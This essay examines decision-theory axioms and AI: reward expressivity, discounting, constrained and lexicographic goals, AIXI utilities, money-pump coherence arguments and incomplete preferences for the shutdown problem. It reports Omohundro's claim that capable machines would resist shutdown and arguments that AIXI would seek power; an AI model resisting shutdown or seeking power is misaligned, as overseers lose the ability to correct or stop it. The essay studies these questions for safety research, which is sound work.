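Suppose that an outcome is a complete history of everything the agent observes and does. Take any agent at all, and define

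U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one this agent would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Whatever happens, the agent does what it would do, so it always gets a utility of 1, the highest possible score. It therefore maximises expected utility, however it behaves. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point about machines in 2018. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches.

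A function that gave every history the same number would also fit the robot's behaviour, but it would fit any other behaviour equally well. Shah's function is more specific, since the robot would score lower if it behaved differently. We still learn nothing new from it, because we have to know what the robot would do before we can write the function down.

The axioms still have content, because they apply to preferences over all lotteries, including lotteries over whole histories, and an agent that actually had such preferences could violate independence or transitivity. But behaviour alone can't show a violation if we can define outcomes as finely as we like. If the value of an outcome is whatever a utility function fitted to behaviour measures, then a twitching robot values its twitches, and a stone rolling down a hill values rolling exactly as it does.

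The usual reply is that descriptions of outcomes should not include every difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people don't simply prefer coffee to tea. A customer may prefer drinking coffee, while a merchant may prefer stocking it. A good description of the options includes only what the agent cares about.

In an example adapted from Baier, someone pays a cent to swap a peach for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a peach. If outcomes consist of fruit and money, he has ended up with what he started with, minus three cents, and his preferences are circular. But if outcomes are whole histories, he may simply have wanted to make those three swaps. We can say he made a mistake only if we can count having a peach as the same outcome however he got it.

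Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. Maurice can argue that staying at home after turning down the mountains is different from staying at home after turning down Rome, because cowardice is a reasonable thing to care about. The man with the peach would need a similar reason for treating his outcomes as different.

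The rule restores some content to the axioms, but it relies on a judgement about which differences are reasonable to care about. Preferences alone do not supply that judgement, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to get subjective value out of the axioms. Broome aims this argument at followers of Hume who hold that a person may prefer anything at all, so long as her preferences are consistent. He argues that consistency rules out almost nothing unless there are limits on what it is rational to care about, and that accepting such limits means giving up the claim that she may prefer anything.

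A defender of subjective value can reply that the agent's own attitudes should determine what counts as an outcome. If the man with the peach cares only about fruit and money, then those are the outcomes, and he has made a mistake by his own standards. This is a reasonable answer for people, who can reflect on what they care about and tell us. But it abandons the behavioural reading, because the swaps look the same whether he cares about the fruit or about the swapping. For the twitching robot, we would need evidence beyond its twitches, such as its design or internal workings.

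## Can the goals given to a machine be written as a utility?

Behaviour alone could not show whether the twitching robot values its twitches. We have better evidence about a machine we built ourselves, because we know how it makes decisions. Suppose a programmer writes a route planner that estimates the probability of each travel time on each route and picks the route with the shortest expected time. The planner ranks gambles by the expected value of a function, so it satisfies the four axioms. It has a vNM utility by construction. (Whether machines that nobody built this way would come to have one is a separate question.)

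A route planner's utility function can favor short journeys without the planner valuing them. The programmer decided that the planner should count minutes and ignore fuel and scenery, perhaps because drivers like to arrive early or because her employer told her to. If the function expresses anyone's values, they are hers or those of the people she works for.

A designer has to turn what she wants into numbers. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), the designer, Alice, has a task in mind and has to convey it to Bob, a learning agent who may be able to observe much less of the world than she can. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls goals "objective" if they come from a designer like Alice and "subjective" if they are the agent's own. These labels indicate whose goals they are, not whether value depends on attitudes,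 so an "objective" goal may be only a matter of Alice's taste.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to a high total reward. For example, a designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly might give it a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out, which ends the task. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

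In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of rewards, where a reward is a single number the agent receives at each step. If he is right, an agent that could learn to maximise any reward could learn to pursue any goal.

The hypothesis is about whether a reward can express a goal, not whether training on that reward produces an agent that pursues the goal. Abel and colleagues assume that Bob maximises reward and leave aside how the reward affects his learning. A real trained agent may not maximise reward, so unlike the route planner, it doesn't have a utility by construction.

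Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Suppose the goal is to follow a particular policy, a rule that fixes what to do in each state of the environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward can always express this goal by giving +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. Such a reward is much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, and about as uninformative, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before she can write the reward down.

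Specifying only the best policy also leaves out how bad the other policies are. In a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best policy but does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing still. A designer will usually care about that difference, since learning agents make mistakes. The more interesting version of the hypothesis therefore treats a goal as a ranking of everything the agent might do.

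### Whole histories and single steps

A history is the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. If histories are the outcomes, the four axioms apply to them directly, and the theorem gives every history h a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues note that we can then always define a reward for each step t as the amount it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If the utility of a history starts at 0 and goes to 3, then 2, then 7 as it gets longer, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, and they add up to 7. So a total reward can express any goal that obeys the four axioms, provided that each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

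This is a weak result, because such a reward may be impossible for any limited machine to compute, and it is hard to learn from. An agent that chooses between two actions ten times has 1,024 possible sequences of actions, and the axioms allow their utilities to be unrelated. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, so twenty numbers are enough for the same ten choices.

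Some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward over a given set of states. In an example adapted from Abel and colleagues, a robot paints two doors, each red or blue, and its owner wants them to be different colours. Suppose the state records only which door the robot is painting. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers, one for each colour on each door. The two good results, red–blue and blue–red, together use each number once, and so do the two bad results, red–red and blue–blue. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so the good results can't both score higher than both bad ones.

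The owner's preferences are reasonable and break none of the four axioms. A utility of 1 for different colours and 0 for matching colours represents them. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it is. No Markov reward expresses this task if the state is only the agent's position.

The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the state also records the colour of the first door, the designer can give a reward of 1 for painting the second door the other colour. Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends on how finely we describe the states, just as whether an agent violates the axioms depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. The difference is that a designer can decide what her machine tracks, although tracking more gives it more to learn.

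Abel and colleagues also checked how common the problem is. They took small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. For each set, an algorithm either found a Markov reward that made exactly those policies the best or established that none existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and sets whose policies were less alike were less likely to have one. The failures are therefore not confined to a few contrived cases, but random sets of policies may not look much like tasks that people want done, so these shares are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in practice.

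The designer also needs to know which environment the machine will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

Another of their examples is less troubling. Alice wants Bob to take a certain action in a state that he will never reach. No reward can express this wish, because policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude the example by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good. A designer may care a great deal about what her machine would do in an emergency that never happens, but presumably she cares because she thinks it could happen. If so, she should give the emergency some probability, and then policies that handle it differently no longer produce the same histories.

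### When rewards add up

Bowling and colleagues found a fifth axiom that is exactly what a Markov reward requires. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the step t followed by the history A. The axiom is that each step t has a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all histories A and B (or lotteries over histories),

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

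The requirement is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a wonderful holiday or a dull errand, and one of the two will start with an hour's wait. The agent must not care which one starts with the wait. If γ(t) is less than 1, the weights are no longer equal, and the agent may prefer to have the wait before the errand.

In terms of utility, the axiom means that

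u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. If r(t) is the utility of the step t on its own, the equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

The equation adds the reward for a step to the discounted value of whatever comes next. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and the wait has a reward of −1 and a discount of ½. With the wait first, A is worth 4 and B is worth 1, so the difference between them halves from 6 to 3. Applying the equation at every step gives the total r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on.

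Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a representation of this kind if and only if they obey all five axioms. The discount can differ from step to step. A constant discount of 0.9 gives the usual discounted sum, and a constant discount of 1 gives a plain sum. A discount of 0 marks the end of a task, after which nothing counts. Tasks that never end have no final total to compare, so Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it has produced so far always rank at least as high as the other's.

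Multiplying all these rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best, but adding a constant to each of them can, unlike with vNM utilities. If the designer of the maze robot adds 2 to the reward for every step, the robot receives +1 for each step inside the maze and does best by never leaving.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a condition that is easier to judge, which they call memorylessness. An agent meets it if the way it ranks futures from a given state does not depend on how it reached that state. The preferences of the owner of the two doors violate this condition, because whether she wants the second door red depends on the colour of the first.

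Memorylessness alone does not produce a sum of rewards. Suppose it holds, and compare the utilities of various futures with the utilities of the same futures after some step t. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking of lotteries. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other, so

u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A), with m(t) > 0.

Each step therefore has two numbers, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows, and the multiplier may be greater than 1. Suppose two roads lead to the same market, and on one of them a trader picks up a permit that doubles all her later profits. She ranks the deals at the market in the same order whichever road she took. But a deal worth 10 without the permit is worth 20 with it, so no single reward for the deal is right in both cases. A multiplier of 2 on the road with the permit solves the problem,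 as would including the permit in the description of the state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get back to a plain sum of rewards. Roughly, the past may affect neither the order of the agent's preferences about the future nor their strength when weighed against other gambles. Every multiplier is then 1. They also consider a still stronger axiom, under which only the starting state and the final state matter. That suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where the whole performance is judged.

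| Added to the four axioms | Utility of a step t followed by a history A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number, whatever A is worth on its own |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(A), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(A), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(A) |
| Only the start and end states matter | A score for the final state minus a score for the starting state |

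Most work in reinforcement learning adds the restriction that the discount is the same at every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that such a discount cannot fit. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

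Suppose that jumping down from the middle path immediately is worth 80, and walking one more step first is worth 70. With a constant discount of 0.9, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Suppose that jumping all the way down from the high path immediately is worth 70, and walking one more step first is worth 60. By the same calculation, a step on the high path has a reward of −3, and staying there forever is worth −30. The rewards therefore rank the middle path above the high path, although the agent prefers the high path. Pitis shows that no constant discount below 1 avoids this reversal.

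Letting the discount vary solves this problem. Suppose each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of ⅞, and each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of ½. Staying on the middle path is then worth 0, staying on the high path is worth 50, and the values of the delayed jumps are also right. Pitis derives variable discounts like these from seven axioms: the usual four, plus three about planning over time. His discounts may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

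He also proves that a constant discount can still give the best policy its correct value, with errors only in the values of worse policies. A designer can therefore ignore the problem if she is confident that her machine will find the best policy, but not if she needs to compare flawed ones.

If only the best policy matters, different rewards can express the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets herself the extra goal of beating yesterday's time. If she scores a point for every minute she improves and loses nothing for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate between running ten minutes slower one day and ten minutes faster the next. This cycle earns her nothing overall if she also loses a point for every minute she slows down. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra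 rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they balance in this way.

Abel and Ho compare a reward to a sentence and the preferences behind it to the sentence's meaning. Two rewards mean the same thing if they lead to the same ranking of policies, and a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. On this view, we can't infer how much a designer values a step from the reward she attaches to it. For example, points for beating yesterday's time may only be there to keep a runner training.

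### A limit on the chance of failure

The goals so far have obeyed the four axioms, even when no Markov reward expressed them. Some goals that people might well give a machine violate the axioms. Suppose a designer wants a machine to gain as much as possible while keeping the chance of failure at or below 1%. The designer then prefers any lottery within the limit to any that exceeds it, and among lotteries within the limit, prefers the one with the higher gain.

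| Lottery | Gain | Chance of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 1% | Yes |
| M | 5 | 0% | Yes |
| N | 10 | 2% | No |
| Half L, half N | 10 | 1.5% | No |
| Half M, half N | 7.5 | 1% | Yes |

L is better than M, because both are within the limit and L has the higher gain. But when each is mixed half and half with N, only L's mixture exceeds the limit, so M's mixture is better. This reversal violates independence, so the goal has no vNM utility, and no reward can express it, even one that depends on the whole history.

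Replacing the limit with a penalty of k units for each failure does not help. L is then better than M only if 10 − 0.01k > 5, so k must be less than 500. But M's mixture is better than L's only if 7.5 − 0.01k > 10 − 0.015k, so k must be more than 500.

The same goal violates continuity. L is at the limit, so mixing in any amount of N takes the mixture over 1% and makes it worse than M.

Reinforcement learning researchers call problems with such limits "constrained", and Csaba Szepesvári raised them as a challenge to the reward hypothesis in 2020. Bowling and colleagues answer that these goals lead to odd behaviour over time. Suppose a fair coin will give the machine N if it lands tails and a choice between L and M if it lands heads. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose M on heads, since that keeps the overall chance of failure at 1%. But once the coin has landed heads, N is no longer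 possible, and L is within the limit and better than M. The machine will switch to L unless it still counts a risk it no longer faces. Bowling and colleagues think a choice should not depend on events that could have happened but didn't.

This objection is good if the limit applies to one machine, but weaker if the designer is responsible for a thousand. About 500 will get N, and about 10 of those will fail. If the rest choose L, about 5 more will fail, which takes the fleet's failure rate over 1%, and all of these are actual failures rather than hypothetical ones. The designer could then treat the whole fleet's record as the outcome and give a low utility to records with many failures. That obeys the axioms, but it is a goal for the fleet, and each machine would need to take account of the others.

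A designer might instead refuse to trade safety for gain at all. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This "Safety First" goal violates continuity but not independence. It ranks M above L because M has no chance of failure, and it ranks M's mixture above L's because M's mixture has a lower chance of failure, so the preference does not reverse.

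Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which obey every axiom except continuity still have a kind of expected utility, but it is a list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, we look at the first number in each list and move on to the next only if there is a tie. For Safety First, Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough. The machine compares the chances of staying safe and, if they are equal, the expected gains. This avoids the trouble with the coin, but the gain can only break ties. If nearly every action carries a tiny and slightly different risk, the gain will almost never affect the machine's choice. Some researchers think that goals in general need several rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

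### Replacing reward in a universal agent

We can also drop rewards and give a machine a utility over whole histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) does this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a broad class of programs could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly, but it is a standard model of a very general learner. Wyeth and Hutter want a model whose goals a designer can set more freely, partly because of the argument that AIXI would seek power to secure its reward, whatever rewards its creators chose.

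Their version replaces the total reward with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuous here means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough, which is a different condition from the continuity axiom. Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Never pressing is worth 0. Whenever the agent plans to press, it would do better to wait one more step. Their condition excludes this utility function, because a history in which the agent presses very late is worth nearly 1, while a history in which it never presses is worth 0, even though the two are identical until the press.

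A harder problem comes from AIXI's beliefs. Some of the programs it considers stop making predictions partway through a history, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The probabilities of what happens next may therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose that after some history a program gives a 50% chance of a continuation worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth 2, the lowest possible value. The expected utility is unclear because the remaining 20% is missing.

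The usual answer is that the missing 20% is the chance that the agent dies. The designer must also give a utility to unfinished histories. If the unfinished history here has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6. Once both finished and unfinished histories have utilities, the calculation is ordinary expected utility.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that we could equally treat the missing 20% as ignorance, using imprecise probability, a theory in which an agent's beliefs can be a set of probability distributions. Here the set contains every way of dividing the missing 20% among the continuations. To get a single number, they use the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The worst case puts all of the missing 20% on the continuation worth 2, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

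For utilities that are never negative, the worst-case rule gives the same result as ordinary expected utility when a history that breaks off is given the utility of its worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation has no further reward. The rule then matches the usual treatment of AIXI, in which the agent keeps the reward it has collected and gets nothing more.

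With other rewards, the two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a dangerous action with a reward of 2. Each time it takes the dangerous action, half of the remaining probability goes missing before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by ½, the next by ¼ and so on, so always choosing safety is worth 1. If the missing probability is read as death, always choosing danger is worth only ⅔. If it is read as ignorance, the worst the agent can imagine is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since no reward is lower than that. Always choosing danger is then worth 4/3, so an agent following the pessimistic rule chooses danger.

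The worst-case rule has a technical advantage, since under suitable conditions an algorithm can approximate its values from below, which isn't always possible on the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. A designer who has specified a utility for every infinite history must still decide how her machine should treat the missing probability, and in the last example that decision determines whether the machine takes the dangerous action.

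## Will capable machines be driven to obey the axioms?

The route planner in the last section has a utility function because a programmer gave it one. Programmers don't write one into most AI systems, but some AI researchers expect capable machines to acquire one anyway. They argue that if an agent breaks the axioms, someone can get it to lose things it wants through trades it willingly accepts. A capable machine would not let that happen, they conclude, so it will obey the axioms and behave as though it maximised expected utility.

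In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that machines able to improve themselves would converge on an architecture taken from von Neumann's work in economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he added that such machines would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions unless their designers prevented it. He explained why in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Competitors in a market or in nature punish only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, he argued, but a machine that can examine and rewrite its own code can look for all of its weaknesses, and has a reason to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. He concluded that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it plays no chess while it is off.

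Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. His more guarded conclusion is that if we never see a machine working against itself, the best first guess is that it will look to us, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximizer.

Philosophers who defend the axioms usually claim that rationality requires an agent to obey them. Omohundro instead needs to predict that capable machines will obey them. This prediction doesn't follow from the requirement, since plenty of capable people are irrational in some respect. A machine might also obey the axioms for reasons that have little to do with rationality, such as the way its builders trained it. A much weaker prediction is that something pushes machines towards the axioms, perhaps not very hard.

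### Paying to go round in circles

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. In Omohundro's example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Memphis with $10 and would pay more than a cent for each move it prefers. It pays a dealer one cent to move to Chicago, another to move to New York, and a third to return to Memphis. It now has $9.97, and after 333 such rounds it has one cent left.

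The agent could escape the pump by reversing any one of its three preferences. Three cities can be ranked without ties in six ways, and the pump works against none of these rankings. So the argument rules out the cycle without favouring any city.

An agent that looks ahead can see that the trades would lead it in a circle and refuse the first one. But in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosophers Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe a pump that works on such agents too. We can build a pump of this kind from three offers to the agent in Memphis. First, it can pay a cent to stay in Memphis and hear no more offers. If it refuses, it can move to New York for free and hear no more offers. If it refuses that too, it can move to Chicago for free. If it refuses all three, it stays in Memphis and keeps its money.

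The agent works backwards from the last offer, where it would choose Chicago over Memphis. Refusing New York would therefore leave it in Chicago, and it prefers New York, so it would accept. Refusing the first offer would then leave it in New York, and it would rather be in Memphis with one cent less. It pays the cent, although it could have stayed in Memphis for nothing.

Both pumps assume the agent cares only about where it is and how much money it has. If it also likes travelling, it may not have made a mistake, just as the man with the peach may have wanted his three swaps.

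### A penny to avoid any risk

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales breaks the argument into three premises about AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans.

- **Exploitability:** for each of the four axioms, there is a series of trades that leads an agent violating it to a certain loss.
- **Avoidance:** these AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that a machine acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

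Bales rejects all three, though he thinks weaker versions are worth keeping. His case against exploitability rests on continuity. The machine with the Safety First goal ranks any lottery with a chance of disaster below every safe one. It would pay a penny to eliminate a 10% chance of disaster, and the same penny to eliminate a 1% chance or a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The general case works the same way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not give up B for any gamble between A and C, however likely A is. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. By transitivity, it prefers A− to every gamble between A and C. So it will pay a penny to exchange any such gamble for A, however small the chance of C.

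This may be a poor use of a penny, but the agent is not certain to lose. The penny buys a lower chance of the worst outcome, which the agent wants, and very rarely it will prevent that outcome. Bales calls such an agent "quasi-exploitable". In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. He considers his money pumps for the other three axioms compelling, but he too finds only something close to a money pump for continuity.

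Bales doubts that a capable machine would even avoid being quasi-exploitable. Suppose designers build a machine to promote wellbeing, and it counts suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could try to profit by promising infinite value in return for £100. But the machine would have to consider that he might be lying and that the £100 might do more for its goal elsewhere, so violating continuity doesn't obviously make it easy to exploit.

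We could instead give up continuity and predict only that machines will obey the other axioms. Hausner's theorem then provides a list of numbers in place of a single utility. Bales takes this option seriously but worries that the resulting model may be too loose to predict much. He also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, much as an engineer might ignore air resistance. That seems reasonable for some purposes, but it means assuming that the machine obeys continuity rather than showing this from the threat of exploitation.

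### A switch and a coin

Independence does have a pump. Yudkowsky builds one from a version of the Allais choices with bigger prizes.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A the first time and B the second. As in the earlier version with a hundred tickets, no utility function fits this pattern. The second choice is a 50% chance of facing the first, so an agent that obeys independence must choose the same letter both times.

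Suppose a machine has the popular preferences, and a dealer shows it a switch set to A. The dealer will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the machine gets nothing. If it lands tails, the machine gets whichever option from the first choice the switch is set to. Before the toss, the machine in effect faces the second choice, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the machine faces the first choice, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

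| Plan | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | $0 | $1 million |
| Move it to B and leave it there | Loses 1 cent | 90% chance of $5 million, minus 1 cent |
| Move it to B, then back to A on tails | Loses 1 cent | $1 million, minus 2 cents |

Moving the switch and then moving it back is worse than leaving it alone, however the coin lands.

But the machine doesn't have to do this. Before the toss it can compare the three plans, choose the one it prefers and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Here it would move the switch to B and leave it there. It pays one cent for a 45% chance of $5 million, which it preferred to a 50% chance of $1 million, and it never pays the dealer a second cent.

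A machine that can't commit itself can avoid the loss another way. It can foresee that it would move the switch back, and so leave the switch at A and pay nothing. It then misses the gamble it would have liked best, but it hasn't paid to end up back where it started.

Resolute choice also has a drawback. If the coin lands tails, the machine must turn down a certain $1 million for a 90% chance of $5 million, even though it would now prefer the million. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would not do that. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. The plan is then irrelevant, as is what would have happened on heads. Bowling and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they criticised a machine for counting a risk that it no longer faces. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*,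 criticises the principle as very restrictive because it excludes agents that commit themselves to a plan.

Gustafsson argues for the principle at length, and he may be right that resolute agents are irrational, but an engineer could still build one. A machine that stores its plan and carries it out loses nothing to the dealer with the switch, so his trades give it no reason to adopt independence. Anyone who predicts that capable machines will obey the axiom needs to show that resolute machines do badly in some other way, or that few people will build them.

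### Options the machine cannot rank

Completeness matters more to the argument than any other axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. If machines can safely violate completeness, those later arguments lose a premise.

Suppose a machine allocates a charity's grants. Programme A will teach 1,000 people to read, and programme B will help 20 more people to reach the age of sixty. The machine prefers neither to the other. To find out whether it is indifferent or has a gap, we can replace A with a slightly better programme, A+, which will teach 1,010 people to read and which the machine prefers to A. If it was indifferent between A and B, it must prefer A+ to B. If it still has no preference between A+ and B, it has a gap.

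No utility function represents these preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* explains why with an example about pizza toppings. If we treat "no preference" as equal utility, then A+ and A both have the same utility as B. So A+ and A have the same utility as each other, although the machine prefers A+.

Suppose the machine has funding for A+, and someone offers B in exchange. The machine may accept, because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Someone else then offers A in exchange for B, and the machine may accept again. If it makes both trades, it has given up ten readers and gained nothing.

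The agent that travelled in circles could refuse a trade only by acting against one of its preferences, whereas the grant machine could have refused either exchange without doing so. *Absolutist AI* (2023) makes completeness an exception among the axioms for this reason. We can show that agents with gaps in their preferences *may* follow a strategy worse than another they could have followed, but not that they must.

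Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that the theorems behind this argument do not exist. Researchers had written for years about "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose such a losing strategy. Omohundro cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but it concerns agents that already satisfy the axioms and involves no trades or losses. Yudkowsky points to a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, but Thornley replies that Wald assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky describes his own examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says they are not proofs.

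Thornley also proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences can protect themselves by never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the machine refuses A, which is worse than A+. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it doesn't consider refusing a loss. It ends up with B, which it does not consider worse than A+.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defines a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each stage, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is "invulnerable", meaning that its preferences never force it into a certain loss, and that it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain when its preferences merely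 permit it to. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle among them includes a strict preference.

The proofs cover several ways of making a series of choices. Some agents pick the best plan they can see at each stage. If chance events are involved, Petersen's result for these agents requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result for agents that predict their own later choices and reason backwards from them doesn't need this restriction. The result is almost immediate for resolute agents, because they carry out whatever plan they accepted at the start.

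Gustafsson has replied to Thornley that A+ is already gone when someone offers the machine A in exchange for B. Neither of the two remaining options is worse than the other, so the machine has no reason at that point to rule out A. The fact that it could once have had A+ should not affect its choice. Gustafsson adds that the rule is not new, and that his book criticises it under the name "the Conservative Approach" to resolute choice. His defence of completeness therefore depends on decision-tree separability, as his case against the resolute machine with the switch did.

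He also dismisses one of Thornley's points by remarking that lots of people may be irrational. That is a fair defence of a requirement of rationality, but it doesn't help predict what machines will do, because machines may be irrational too. To predict that, we need to know whether a machine could follow Thornley's rule and whether following it would put the machine at a disadvantage. The machine would have to keep a record of the options it has turned down, which doesn't sound difficult, though a machine with complete preferences wouldn't need one. Bales is less convinced than Thornley. He suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI behaves, but he leaves the question open.

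### Would the gaps survive?

One objection is that the rule, even if it works, makes the machine act as if its preferences were complete. Once the machine has exchanged A+ for B, it will always refuse A, just as it would if it preferred B to A. After enough choices like this, all the gaps in its preferences might have closed in practice, and it would act as an expected-utility maximiser.

Petersen responds with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. We can infer from its route which plan it picked, but not that it prefers hay, because it could equally well have set off towards the water. Similarly, a machine that knows what choices lie ahead, or has probabilities for them, picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out without changing its preferences.

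This answer does not cover a machine that meets options it had never considered. Some of the gaps in its ranking may then close in practice. For cases without chance events, Petersen proves that no gaps close unless new options appear, and that even if new ones keep appearing, the machine will always leave some sets of options unranked.

A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen has only moved the problem to the beginning, where the machine closes all the gaps in its preferences at once by choosing a plan. This seems right about any single run of behaviour, since a machine with complete preferences could often have produced the same run. Over many runs, though, the two machines can behave differently. A mule that was indifferent between hay and water would always go to whichever was slightly nearer, while one that strictly preferred hay would always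 walk a little further for it. A mule with a preference gap between hay and water might go to either, regardless of which was slightly nearer.

Thornley wants machines with gaps because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable machine that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The hope is that a machine with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one won't give up anything to influence which happens. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) covers machines that assist people as well as the shutdown problem. It argues that safe machines must leave some options unranked and give some considerations absolute priority over others, as Safety First does.

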